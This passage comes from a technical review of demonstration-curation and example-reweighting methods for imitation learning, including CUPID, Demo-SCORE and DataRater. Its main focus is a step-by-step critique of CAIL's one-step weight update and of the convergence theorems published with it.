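Here $\nabla_\theta \ell(\xi)$ is the gradient of the training loss on that demonstration, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. The product $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(\xi)$ is the shift in the trained parameters, and its inner product with $\nabla_\theta J$ is the change in return. This is a hypergradient, with the return as the outer objective and one weight per demonstration.

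Estimating the gradient of the return requires rollouts. CUPID runs the trained policy repeatedly, marks each run $+1$ for success or $-1$ for failure, and estimates how each demonstration affects the probability of the actions taken in each run. A demonstration scores well if it makes the successful runs more likely and the failed ones less likely. CUPID then removes the lowest-scoring demonstrations, or adds the highest-scoring new ones, and retrains the policy. It scores the data once, whereas CAIL adjusts its weights throughout training.

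Agia and colleagues allowed 100 rollouts per task in simulation and 25 on a real robot arm. Their ranking of demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on two simulated tasks, and after 50 to 100 on a harder one with two arms. Scoring takes about as much computation as training the policy. With few rollouts the scores are noisy, but picking the top demonstrations requires less accuracy than estimating each one's effect.

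A ranking of stored trajectories can miss failures that appear only when the policy runs under new conditions. In one experiment with CUPID, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle, either by sliding it or by picking it up and placing it, and two thirds of the demonstrations used sliding. The experimenters then changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable. The policy trained on all the data only ever slid the bin, and it failed every time. After curation with CUPID, the success rate was 84% to 88%. Every demonstration had succeeded when it was recorded, so ranking them by success would have produced only ties.

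On a second real task, pulling a book from a shelf, CUPID raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. But on one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. The user also has to choose how many demonstrations to keep, and the method ignores interactions between them, so it can keep several that teach the same thing.

A return signal would be harder to use in CAIL than in behaviour cloning. One training step after CAIL's confidence weights change, the learned reward has changed, but the policy has not yet trained on the new reward. A loss on the learned reward can therefore reflect the change immediately, while a loss on the return would reflect it only after at least one policy update.

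### Later influence-based scores

In later work, *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the data affect the prediction loss on a small set of good demonstrations, rather than the return, so its main version needs no rollouts. It computes a gradient for every recorded step, drops the matrix $H$ to save computation, and scores each training step by its greatest similarity to any step in the good set. A demonstration's score is the average over its steps.

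The method needs ten or twenty demonstrations known to be good, plus the gradients, which Lee and colleagues compute for only part of the network. In a simulated task with 100 successful and 100 failed demonstrations, 99.4% of the steps they kept came from successful runs, compared with 67.8% for the best alternative. The resulting policy succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0%. However, they kept exactly as many demonstrations as there were successes, a number users would rarely know. Low prediction loss on good demonstrations is also only a proxy for task success, since small errors in closed-loop control can carry a robot into states that no demonstration covers.

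They also tried a version that scores each demonstration by its similarity to successful rollouts minus its similarity to failed ones. On a cabinet-opening task, they ran the initial policy 20 times and got 5 successes and 15 failures. Training on the 100 highest-scoring of the 150 demonstrations gave a higher success rate than training on all of them.

When Lee and colleagues selected individual steps instead of whole trajectories, they got many near-identical moments, such as the instant of grasping, and lost much of the reaching that came before. Policies trained on this selection did worse. CAIL also scores individual steps, giving each state-action pair a weight, but it doesn't remove any steps and it uses a different learner, so the result doesn't transfer directly. It is still evidence that accurate step-level scores can produce a poor training set.

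*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) accounts for interactions between demonstrations, which CUPID ignores. Suppose three demonstrations have equal CUPID scores, but two of them make the same successful run more likely while the third helps a different one. CUPID's scores give no basis for choosing one pair over another. TUCO records each demonstration's effect on every rollout separately and splits this record into the overall contribution to return, which is CUPID's score, and the remaining pattern. It picks demonstrations one at a time, favouring those with a high contribution and a pattern unlike those of the demonstrations already chosen.

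Zhu and colleagues used it to choose simulated demonstrations to train on alongside a few real ones. On three real-robot tasks, success rates were 65, 35 and 80 percentage points higher than with the full simulated pool. Some of that gain could come from using less simulated data rather than from choosing it well, but they also report beating a random selection of the same size. In the real-robot tests they scored the demonstrations using only recorded successes, so the scores measured support for behaviour that had already worked.

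The matrix $H$ and the per-step gradients require a lot of computation for large networks. *ATHENA* (2026) adapts CUPID's score to $\pi_0$, a large pretrained robot model that takes camera images and written instructions as input.

### Filters learned from rollouts

Influence functions require gradients for every demonstration. Demo-SCORE, introduced in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025), avoids computing these gradients and needs only a small classifier. It trains a policy on all the demonstrations, runs it at several points during training, and labels each run as a success or a failure. The classifier learns to predict whether a robot state, such as a set of joint positions, came from a successful run. Demo-SCORE applies the classifier to every state in each demonstration, discards the demonstrations whose average predicted chance of success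 falls below a threshold, and retrains the policy on the rest.

The classifier thus measures how closely a demonstration resembles the policy's own successes. It can identify problems that a human judge would overlook. When the robot had to pick up a marker pen, the method removed demonstrations that gripped the pen by the edge of its cap, a grip that had worked for the human operator but that the policy could not reproduce reliably.

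In simulation, the main experiments used 100 rollouts at each of four points in training, and the method raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points. On one simulated task the rate rose from 79.9% to 94.4%, and still reached 92.0% with fewer than 100 rollouts in total. On the real robot, Chen and colleagues used 100 to 125 rollouts per task. They chose among classifiers by testing them on rollouts from a later point in training. Without this check, the success rate on the same simulated task fell to 88.5%. A classifier fitted to one version of the policy can learn quirks of that version's rollouts and misjudge the demonstrations.

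Demo-SCORE needs both successes and failures, so it could not be used in the recycling-bin experiment, where the initial policy always failed. It can also treat something that merely correlates with failure as its cause. In the bookshelf task, the robot often pulled the target book out sideways even when another book lay on top, because that motion was associated with the white background in the demonstrations. Agia and colleagues found that Demo-SCORE appeared to treat the stacked book, which was present in the failed runs, as the cause, whereas CUPID removed demonstrations that paired the white background with the sideways pull.

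## Updating the weights by differentiating through an imitation step

The confidence weights don't appear in the ranking loss. The gradient of that loss shows how the discriminator should change, but only the imitation loss trains it. CAIL therefore takes one step of imitation training, computes how each weight affected the result, and changes the weights so that the step would have lowered the ranking loss further.

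### The three-line update

Each iteration $\tau$ of CAIL consists of three steps:

$$\begin{aligned}\theta' &= \theta_\tau - \mu\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}(\theta_\tau,\beta_\tau)\\ \beta_{\tau+1} &= \beta_\tau - \alpha\nabla_\beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta')\\ \theta_{\tau+1} &= \theta_\tau - \mu\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}(\theta_\tau,\beta_{\tau+1})\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mu$ is the learning rate of the networks and $\alpha$ that of the weights. The first line is the pseudo-update, a trial step with the current weights. Its result $\theta'$ is a function of the weights, so the ranking loss at $\theta'$ has a gradient with respect to them. The second line moves the weights down that gradient, and the third repeats the step from $\theta_\tau$ with the new weights.

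Zhang and colleagues begin with a slower version that runs both the trial update and the real update to convergence in every iteration. They then replace each with a single gradient step because nested training loops take quadratic time. The trial step can leave out the policy because neither the weights nor the ranking loss involves it directly.

### The gradient for a single weight

Suppose the batch holds $n$ demonstrated pairs, and let $g_i$ be pair $i$'s inner gradient, the gradient of $-\log D$ at that pair with respect to the discriminator's parameters. The trial step is then

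$$\theta' = \theta_\tau - \mu\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\beta_i g_i + g_\pi\Big),$$

where $g_\pi$ comes from the policy's own pairs. Increasing $\beta_i$ by one unit shifts $\theta'$ by $-\frac{\mu}{n}g_i$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta')}{\partial\beta_i} = -\frac{\mu}{n}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta')\cdot g_i.$$

Training on pair $i$ moves the discriminator along $-g_i$. If the dot product is positive, this lowers the ranking loss, so the weight rises. If it is negative, the weight falls.

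Expanding the two gradients shows which pairs gain. In AIRL, $g_i = -(1-D_i)\nabla f(x_i)$, where $x_i$ is the state-action pair. When two ranked trajectories are in the wrong order, the weight of pair $i$ changes by

$$\frac{\alpha\mu}{n}(1-D_i)\Big[\sum_{t\in\text{better}}\gamma^t k(x_t,x_i) - \sum_{t\in\text{worse}}\gamma^t k(x_t,x_i)\Big], \qquad k(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

The function $k$ measures how similar two pairs are, and is large when a training step that raises the learned reward at one also raises it at the other. A demonstrated step gains weight when it is more similar to the steps of the better trajectory than to those of the worse one. Through this similarity, ten ranked trajectories can influence 10,000 weights, including those of demonstrations that nobody ranked.

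The similarity may not reflect skill, however. If the better ranked runs in Reacher happened to have their targets on the left, demonstrations that reach left would gain weight whatever their quality. A pair unlike anything in the ranked runs gets a gradient near zero, so its weight barely changes. The same is true of a pair that the discriminator is nearly certain came from the demonstrations, because $1-D_i$ is close to zero.

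CAIL rescales the weights to a mean of 1 inside the loss, so the gradient also passes through the rescaling. This subtracts the weighted average of all the pairs' gradients from each pair's gradient. A pair then gains weight only if it lowers the ranking loss more than the average pair does.

### One iteration in numbers

Suppose two demonstrated actions in the same state have features A = (1,0) and B = (0,1). The learned reward is linear, $f = \theta\cdot x$, and $\theta$ starts at (0,0). The example uses $D = e^f/(1+e^f)$, which omits the policy term of AIRL's discriminator to keep the arithmetic short. The policy takes each action half the time, so its average feature is (½,½). Both confidence weights are 1, the ranking puts A above B, $\mu$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 1.

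1. **Trial step.** $D$ is one half everywhere, so $g_A = (-\tfrac12,0)$ and $g_B = (0,-\tfrac12)$. Their average, $(-\tfrac14,-\tfrac14)$, cancels the policy's contribution of $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$, and $\theta'$ stays at (0,0).
2. **Weight step.** A and B tie, where the ranking loss has a slope of $-\tfrac12$, so its gradient in $\theta$ is $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The dot product with $g_A$ is ¼ and with $g_B$ is −¼. Multiplying by $\alpha\mu/n = 0.05$ gives changes of ±0.0125, and the weights become 1.0125 and 0.9875.
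3. **Real step.** The two contributions no longer cancel. The gradient is $(-0.003125, 0.003125)$, so $\theta$ becomes $(0.0003125,-0.0003125)$.

The trial step did not change the discriminator, but the method needs only the derivative of the step with respect to the weights.

The learned reward of A now exceeds that of B by 0.000625, which is more than the smoothing width $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, so the ranking loss and its gradient are both zero. The next trial step widens the gap, so the weights don't change in that iteration either. If they stayed at these values, a fully trained policy would choose A 50.6% of the time, whereas with the ideal weights of 2 and 0 it would choose A every time.

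A larger $\alpha$ would move the weights further before the gradient vanished. With $\alpha = 100$, they would jump to 2.25 and −0.25, and the negative weight would need clipping. The steps are much smaller in real training, where the batch holds thousands of pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that CAIL worked stably in Ant with $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 100 and $\mu$ from $3\times10^{-5}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$.

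The equations describe plain gradient descent, but Zhang and colleagues train the networks with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. In the example, a first Adam step would move each parameter by the full 0.1, giving a gap of 0.2 instead of 0.000625. If their trial step follows the equations, they update the weights using a different step from the one the networks take.

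### The exact hypergradient

The exact hypergradient answers a different question, namely how the ranking loss would change if the inner learner trained to convergence after each change in the weights. At convergence, $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}(\theta^*,\beta) = 0$. Changing a weight upsets this equation, and $\theta^*$ has to move to restore it. Differentiating the equation gives $d\theta^*/d\beta_i = -\frac1n H^{-1}g_i$, and therefore

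$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}}{d\beta_i} = -\frac1n\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}g_i,$$

where $H$ is again the matrix of second derivatives of the inner loss. This is CUPID's formula with the ranking loss in place of the policy's return. CAIL's version replaces $H^{-1}$ with the learning rate $\mu$ and $\theta^*$ with $\theta'$.

In the example, with the policy held fixed, $H$ is ¼ times the identity matrix. The exact gradient for A's weight is −0.5, forty times the one-step value of −0.0125. One weight step with $\alpha = 1$ would produce weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and a fully trained policy would choose A 75% of the time. Both versions stop with zero ranking loss, and the difference between 50.6% and 75% comes entirely from the size of the weight step.

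The two gradients can also have opposite signs for the same weight. $H^{-1}$ gives more influence to directions in which the inner loss has little curvature, because the discriminator moves a long way along them before it settles. That movement takes many steps, and the trial step includes only the first. Suppose there are two parameters with curvatures 1 and 0.01, the pair's inner gradient is (1, 1), and the gradient of the ranking loss is (1, −0.1). The dot product is 0.9, so CAIL would raise the weight. The exact calculation gives $1/1 - 0.1/0.01 = -9$, so the weight should fall. With $\mu = 0.1$, differentiating through two or eight inner steps still gives the wrong sign, and getting the right one takes 106 steps.

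### The policy's response

The formula with $H$ applies to a loss that a single learner minimises, but CAIL's inner problem is a game between two networks. A new weight changes the discriminator, the policy adapts to the new reward and produces different pairs, and those pairs change the discriminator again.

Let $\phi$ be the discriminator's parameters, $\psi$ the policy's, and let subscripts denote second derivatives. Differentiating both equilibrium conditions and eliminating the policy gives

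$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}}{d\beta_i} = -\frac1n\,\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}^\top\Big(\mathcal{L}^D_{\phi\phi} - \mathcal{L}^D_{\phi\psi}\,(\mathcal{L}^G_{\psi\psi})^{-1}\mathcal{L}^G_{\psi\phi}\Big)^{-1}g_i,$$

provided the inverses exist. The first matrix is $H$ for the discriminator alone, and the product subtracted from it is the policy's response. CAIL's one-step update omits this response.

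Omitting this response can matter a great deal. With GAIL's discriminator, the response completely cancels the effect of the weights. The discriminator ends at one half for any weights, so the exact hypergradient is zero, but the one-step gradient would not be.

AIRL is less sensitive because its ideal learned reward depends on how often the policy visits each state but not on the actions it takes there. If the weights of all demonstrated pairs in one state rise by 10% and the policy stays fixed, the learned reward for each pair rises by $\log 1.1 \approx 0.095$. The policy then starts to visit the state more often, and once its visits have risen by 10%, the learned reward returns to its original value. The trial step includes only the initial rise. Shifting weight between two actions in the same state has a more lasting effect, although the policy will then reach different states.

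### Origins in image classification

The update comes from work on training image classifiers. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) considers large training sets with wrong labels or too few examples of some classes, plus a small set of clean examples. Its method sets all the weights in a batch to zero, expresses the next training step as a function of them, and takes one gradient step on the weights to lower the resulting loss on the clean examples. It then replaces negative weights with zero and rescales the rest to sum to one.

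Ren and colleagues obtained the same dot-product gradient. For a network of fully connected layers, they showed that it is a sum over layers, where each term multiplies the similarity between the layer's inputs by the similarity between the gradients at that layer. A training image gains weight when it resembles a clean image and changes the network in the same direction.

*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaces the temporary weights with a small network that takes an example's current training loss and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Its algorithm has the same three lines as CAIL's, in the same order, with the network's parameters in place of the weights. Shu and colleagues argue that an explicit weighting function keeps the weights steadier during training than Ren and colleagues' method does. *CMW-Net* (2022), a later extension, also makes the weighting depend on the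 class.

Zhang and colleagues cite neither paper. Unlike both, CAIL keeps a separate weight for each state-action pair across iterations. Any pair can have any weight, but a weight changes directly only when its pair is in the batch. The 200 Ant demonstrations contain 200,000 steps, so with batches of 5,000, each weight would be updated directly once every 40 iterations on average. A weighting function would update similar pairs together and could also assign weights to new demonstrations.

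CAIL's outer loss also uses weaker information. Ren and colleagues have the correct label for each clean image, so their outer loss has a target for every example. CAIL's ranking gives only the order of total rewards over whole runs.

### Short-horizon bias

A one-step trial can favour changes that help immediately but hurt later. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied this problem for the learning rate and for momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. They began with a quadratic loss over 1,000 parameters, with very uneven curvature and noisy gradients. Choosing both settings to minimise the loss one step ahead gave a final loss of 63.86, compared with 42.19 for the best constant settings and 4.25 for a schedule optimised for the loss after 250 steps.

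Noise makes the parameters jump around in the steep directions of the loss, and lowering the learning rate immediately reduces this movement. The one-step criterion therefore cuts the learning rate early, which nearly stops progress along the flat directions. The bias arises only with both noise and uneven curvature. Without noise, the one-step schedule matched the optimised one.

The effect was larger in a neural network that classified handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was more than a thousand times higher with a learning rate schedule tuned for the loss after 100 steps than with one tuned for 20,000 steps. Wu, Ren and colleagues also tried to remove the noise by using the same batch for every look-ahead step, but the learning rates then grew too large and training became unstable.

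Neither of the 2018 papers tested weights on training data. Mengye Ren is a lead author of both. The reweighting paper rescales the weights in each batch partly because they would act as a learning rate if their total were free to change. Doubling all of them, for example, would double the step on the weighted examples. CAIL's rescaling largely prevents this too, but it fixes the mean over the whole collection, so the mean in a single batch can still vary.

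Rescaling does not correct the choice between one pair and another. The problem in the example with curvatures of 1 and 0.01 has the same cause as the bias in the learning rate, which is that a short trial makes little progress in the slow directions. Some bias of this kind is likely in CAIL, because its inner training is noisy and its discriminator probably has uneven curvature. The size of the bias is unknown because Zhang and colleagues did not compare one trial step with several.

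Once every ranked trajectory is in order, the one-step and exact gradients are both zero. Many weightings have zero loss, so the bias in the one-step gradient affects which of them training reaches and how long it takes.

### Reweighting since CAIL

*Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) is a later theoretical analysis of when this kind of update works. It studies the same loop for very wide networks that sort examples into two classes, some with wrong labels. If examples of the same class look similar to the network and examples of different classes look dissimilar, training passes through three phases. First, the weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1 and those of mislabelled examples fall to 0. The weights then stay there while the network learns the clean set. Finally, once the loss on the clean set is small, approximation errors outweigh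 the gradient, and the weights of mislabelled examples can rise again. In an experiment on handwritten digits, these weights drifted slightly above zero late in training.

The clean-set loss in this analysis stays positive until the predictions are nearly exact, so the weights have time to reach 0 and 1. In the two-action example, CAIL's ranking loss had reached zero by the time the weights had moved little more than 1%.

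Zhang, Holtz and colleagues also propose a method that needs less computation because it skips the trial step. It measures how similar a training example's features in the network's last hidden layer are to a clean example's, and uses the labels to decide whether that similarity raises or lowers the training example's weight. A similar shortcut might suit CAIL, whose weight gradient is also a similarity, with the order of the ranked runs determining the sign.

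*DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, applies the idea to language models. It trains a network of 50 million parameters to rate pieces of text. A softmax function turns the ratings in a batch into weights that sum to one. Eight language models of 400 million parameters each train on the weighted batches, and the rater's gradient comes from their loss on held-out text from the same source. After training, the rater discards the text it rates lowest, and new models train on the rest. In the best case, a model of 1 billion parameters matched its baseline with 46.6% less computation, counting the computation for filtering but not for training the rater. The gains were small on a dataset that its creators had already filtered strictly.

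| Method | Form of the weights | Outer loss | Inner steps differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Recomputed for each batch | Loss on clean labelled images | 1 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | Small network applied to the training loss | Loss on clean labelled images | 1 |
| CAIL | One stored number per state-action pair | Order of ranked trajectories | 1 |
| DataRater | Network applied to the text | Loss on held-out text | 2 |

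Calian and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 inner steps and found that 2 worked about as well as more. This is mild evidence that a short trial is enough to judge data. But eight steps is much shorter than a full training run, and in the example with uneven curvature, the sign was wrong at both two and eight steps. Their inner models also have no opponent that adapts to the weights. Unlike CAIL, they restart the inner models periodically so that the rater trains on models at different stages of learning.

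Two other methods have inner problems closer to CAIL's. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) weights images while training a classifier to withstand deliberately altered inputs, and derives its weight gradient from a single gradient step. *From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) trains a model by reinforcement learning in the inner problem and adjusts the reward in the outer problem so that the trained model gives high probability to the observed data. It uses implicit differentiation, which gives the formula with $H^{-1}$, so it accounts for how the trained model responds to the reward. Its inner problem is simpler than CAIL's because the reward stays fixed while the model trains and there is no discriminator.

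### Memory and computing time

The compute needed to differentiate through a gradient depends mainly on the size of the network and the number of steps in the trial. CAIL needs little because its discriminator is small and its trial has one step. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute this to the small number of weights, since each pair has a single number as its weight and a batch has only thousands of pairs. But the number of weights hardly affects the compute, because one backward pass gives the gradients for all of them.

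Ren and colleagues estimate that their method takes about three times as long as ordinary training. Each iteration needs a pass over the training batch, another over the clean examples, a backward pass through the first backward pass, and a final weighted update. CAIL should add proportionally less time, because the extra work involves only the discriminator, while running and training the policy take as long as in AIRL.

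Longer trials require more memory, because backpropagation has to store the network's parameters at every step. Wu, Ren and colleagues avoided this with forward-mode differentiation, which carries the derivatives along during training. It requires a separate calculation for each setting, which takes little computation for two settings but would be impractical for 10,000 weights. DataRater uses a technique called MixFlow-MG to reduce the memory for its two-step trials, but training the rater still takes about 58.4% of the computation needed to train one model with 1 billion parameters. Calian and colleagues expect to spread that computation over the many models that will use the filtered data.

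Implicit differentiation doesn't require storing the steps, but it does require solving a system of equations with $H$. CAIL's discriminator has slightly more than 10,000 parameters, so $H$ would have over 100 million entries and take at least 400 megabytes, which would have fit in the 10 gigabytes of memory that Zhang and colleagues used. The bigger obstacle is that the formula holds only at convergence, and reaching convergence again after every change in the weights would require many new runs of the policy.

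In robotics, computation is still a common objection to methods that score data by its effect on a policy. Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) write in *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning* that recent curation methods such as DataRater and CUPID often require substantial computation because they repeatedly train or evaluate policies. Their method selects simulated demonstrations without using a policy.

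Zhang and colleagues ran CAIL on a single processor. A run took about 21 minutes in Reacher, 4.8 hours in Ant and 39 hours on the real robot arm. For the simulated arm, the paper gives 44.731 seconds, but Cao's dissertation gives 44,731 seconds, or 12.4 hours, which is much more plausible. Neither gives the time for AIRL without the weight updates, so how much time they add is unknown.

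## What the convergence proofs establish

Zhang and colleagues claim to prove that CAIL's weights converge to the optimal weights at a rate of $O(1/\sqrt T)$, where $T$ is the number of training steps. They base this claim on two theorems, proved in the *Appendix of Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021). The main inequalities in both theorems hold after small corrections, but they don't support the claim. Theorem 1 would hold for almost any way of choosing the weights, and Theorem 2 bounds a quantity that is small only because the step size is small.

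### Theorem 1: an outer loss that never rises

A function is Lipschitz-smooth with constant $L$ if its gradients at any two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the points. Theorem 1 has three assumptions.

1. The outer loss is Lipschitz-smooth in the network parameters $\theta$, with constant $L$.
2. At every step, and for some constant $C \ge 0$, the inner and outer gradients are aligned:

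$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta_{\tau+1})\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}(\theta_\tau,\beta_{\tau+1}) \;\ge\; C\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}(\theta_\tau,\beta_{\tau+1})\|^2.$$

3. The networks' learning rate satisfies $\mu \le 2C/L$.

The conclusion is that $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta_{\tau+1}) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta_\tau)$, so the outer loss never rises from one iteration to the next.

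The proof takes a few lines. A smooth function can exceed its straight-line approximation by at most $L/2$ times the squared distance. The networks move by $-\mu\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$, so

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta_{\tau+1})-\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta_\tau) \;\le\; -\mu\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}} + \tfrac{L}{2}\mu^2\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}\|^2 \;\le\; -\big(\mu C-\tfrac{L}{2}\mu^2\big)\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}\|^2,$$

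and the last expression is zero or negative when $\mu \le 2C/L$. Zhang and colleagues evaluate the outer gradient at $\theta_{\tau+1}$, although the lemma they cite needs it at $\theta_\tau$. The slip is harmless. The same lemma applies to $-\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$, and using it backwards from $\theta_{\tau+1}$ gives exactly the bound they print.

The constant $C$ has to be positive for the theorem to mean anything, because $C=0$ would force the learning rate to zero.

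### What the alignment condition demands

The theorem assumes that the gradients of the inner and outer losses point in similar directions. Zhang and colleagues describe this alignment condition as a natural requirement, and they are right that training on the inner loss can lower the outer loss only if it holds. But the confidence weights are supposed to produce this alignment, and the theorem assumes that they already have.

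The fork shows the problem. Suppose the learned reward starts at zero for both turns, the policy turns each way half the time, and the ranking puts left above right. With equal weights, the demonstrations contain 20% left turns, so inner training lowers the reward for turning left and raises the reward for turning right. Following the outer gradient would do the opposite, and the dot product is $-0.15$. In general, the dot product is $w/2 - 1/4$, where $w$ is the weighted share of left turns. It is positive only if $w$ exceeds one half, which requires a weight of more than 2.5 on each left turn. Weights that large would already make a fully trained learner rank the two turns correctly.

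The proof deals with this by changing the algorithm so that the networks update only when the inequality holds, and otherwise $\theta_{\tau+1}=\theta_\tau$. This skip rule appears neither in CAIL's published update nor in the implementation details. With this rule, the loss never rises because the algorithm rejects the steps that might raise it.

The rule would also prevent CAIL from succeeding, because it rejects any step that would put every ranked pair in the right order. Once the pairs are in order, the outer gradient is zero, so the left side of the inequality is zero and the inequality fails for any positive $C$ unless the inner gradient is also zero.

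In the two-action example from the previous section, the first iteration already put the two actions in the right order, so the skip rule rejects that step. In the next iteration, the trial step uses the new weights and lands on the same point, so the weights don't change either, and the rule rejects the step again. Training never leaves the initial tie. If the condition used the outer gradient at $\theta_\tau$ instead, the networks could take this step but none afterwards. CAIL's policies did learn their tasks, so the experiments almost certainly ran without the rule, in which case Theorem 1 doesn't describe them.

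### A theorem that holds for any weights

The proof never uses the rule for updating the weights. The new weights $\beta_{\tau+1}$ appear only inside the inner gradient. So the theorem would also hold for random weights, weights moved in exactly the wrong direction, or weights all equal to 1, as in AIRL, as long as training skipped every network step that failed the alignment test.

Zhang and colleagues infer from Theorem 1 that the learner ends with a lower outer loss than it would have had without reweighting. Showing this would require comparing a training run with reweighting to one without it, but the theorem only compares consecutive steps of a single run.

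They also state that the outer loss stays the same if its gradient with respect to the weights is zero, which isn't true in general. As in the previous section, the discriminator's gradient is a weighted average over the demonstrated pairs plus a term $g_\pi$ from the policy's own pairs. Suppose the outer loss's gradient with respect to the network parameters is perpendicular to every demonstrated pair's gradient but has a positive dot product with $g_\pi$. Then its gradient with respect to the weights is zero, but the discriminator still changes and the outer loss still falls. The proof instead covers the case where the gradient with respect to the network parameters is zero.

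### Theorem 2: a rate for the weight gradient

Theorem 2 keeps the assumptions of Theorem 1 and adds more. Let $g(\theta,\beta)=\theta-\mu\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}(\theta,\beta)$ be the result of one training step. The additional assumptions are:

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(g(\theta,\beta))$ is Lipschitz-smooth in the weights, with constant $L_1$.
- The gradients of the inner and outer losses have norm at most $\sigma$.
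- The matrix of mixed derivatives $\nabla_\beta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$, which records how each weight changes the training step, has norm at most $\sigma_1$.
- The learning rates depend on the length of training: $\alpha = C_1/\sqrt T$ for the weights, with $0<C_1\le 2/L_1$, and $\mu = C_2/T$ for the networks.

The conclusion is

$$\min_{1\le\tau\le T}\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta_\tau)\|^2\big] \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\right).$$

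The proof splits the change in the outer loss over one iteration into the effects of updating the networks and updating the weights. Updating the networks can raise the loss by at most $3\mu\sigma^2+\frac92L\mu^2\sigma^2$. Updating the weights lowers it by about $\alpha$ times the squared weight gradient, up to an error term. Because the loss is never negative, its total decrease over $T$ iterations can't exceed its starting value. This bounds the sum of the squared weight gradients, and dividing by $T\alpha = C_1\sqrt T$ gives the rate.

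Zhang and colleagues print one factor in the error term as $2\alpha\mu\sigma\sigma_1$, but their argument gives $2\alpha\mu^2\sigma^2\sigma_1^2$. The correct factor is smaller once $\mu\sigma\sigma_1$ is below 1, so the conclusion still holds. The proof does not use the expectation in the statement. It treats every gradient as exact, ignoring the noise from batches and from the policy's runs.

The proof requires the networks' learning rate $\mu$ to shrink as $T$ grows. If $\mu$ were fixed, the networks' possible contribution of $3\mu\sigma^2$ per step would add up, and the bound would grow like $\sqrt T$ instead of shrinking.

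### Why the bound is empty

On the way to this result, the proof derives an inequality that makes the rest unnecessary. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(g(\theta,\beta)) = -\mu\,\big(\nabla_\beta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}\big)^{\!\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\nabla_\beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}\|\le\mu\sigma\sigma_1 = \frac{C_2\sigma\sigma_1}{T}.$$

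This holds at every step, for any weights and any network parameters. The squared gradient is therefore at most $C_2^2\sigma^2\sigma_1^2/T^2$, far below the $1/\sqrt T$ bound in Theorem 2, even if the weights are never updated. The weights affect the outer loss only through one training step of size $\mu$, so a smaller $\mu$ makes the gradient with respect to the weights smaller, whether the weights are good or bad.

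The same bounds limit how far training can move the networks and the confidence weights. Each step moves the networks by at most $\mu\sigma$, so over the whole run they move by at most $C_2\sigma$. Each step moves the confidence weights by at most $\alpha\mu\sigma\sigma_1$, for a total of at most $C_1C_2\sigma\sigma_1/\sqrt T$. The table sets every constant and the initial outer loss to 1.

| | $T$ = 10,000 | $T$ = 1,000,000 |
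|---|---|---|
| Networks' learning rate $\mu$ | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Weights' learning rate $\alpha$ | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Theorem 2's bound on the squared weight gradient | 0.041 | 0.0040 |
| Largest possible squared weight gradient | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-12}$ |
| Farthest the networks can move | 1 | 1 |
| Farthest the weights can move | 0.01 | 0.001 |

At $T = 10{,}000$, Theorem 2's bound is about four million times larger than the largest value the gradient can take. The confidence weights start at 1 and end between 0.99 and 1.01, while the ideal weights at the fork are 5 and 0. Longer training makes this worse, because the weights can move less as $T$ grows. In the limit, the theorem describes AIRL with equal weights, trained within a bounded distance of its random starting point.

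The two theorems also conflict at the fork. The alignment condition holds only if the weight on each left turn is above 2.5, but with these constants the weights can't exceed 1.01, so the skip rule would reject every step.

The weight gradient divided by $\mu$ would be more informative, because dividing removes the step size and leaves the dot products that determine whether each weight rises or falls. With unit constants, the square of this quantity can't exceed 1, but Theorem 2 bounds it by about 4 million.

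A better theorem would have to let the weights' learning rate $\alpha$ grow as $\mu$ shrinks. Apart from the rescaling, one training step is linear in the weights, so $L_1$ is at most $L\mu^2\sigma_1^2$. Much larger values of $\alpha$ would therefore be stable when $\mu$ is small, but Zhang and colleagues hold $C_1$ constant.

### The smoothness constant

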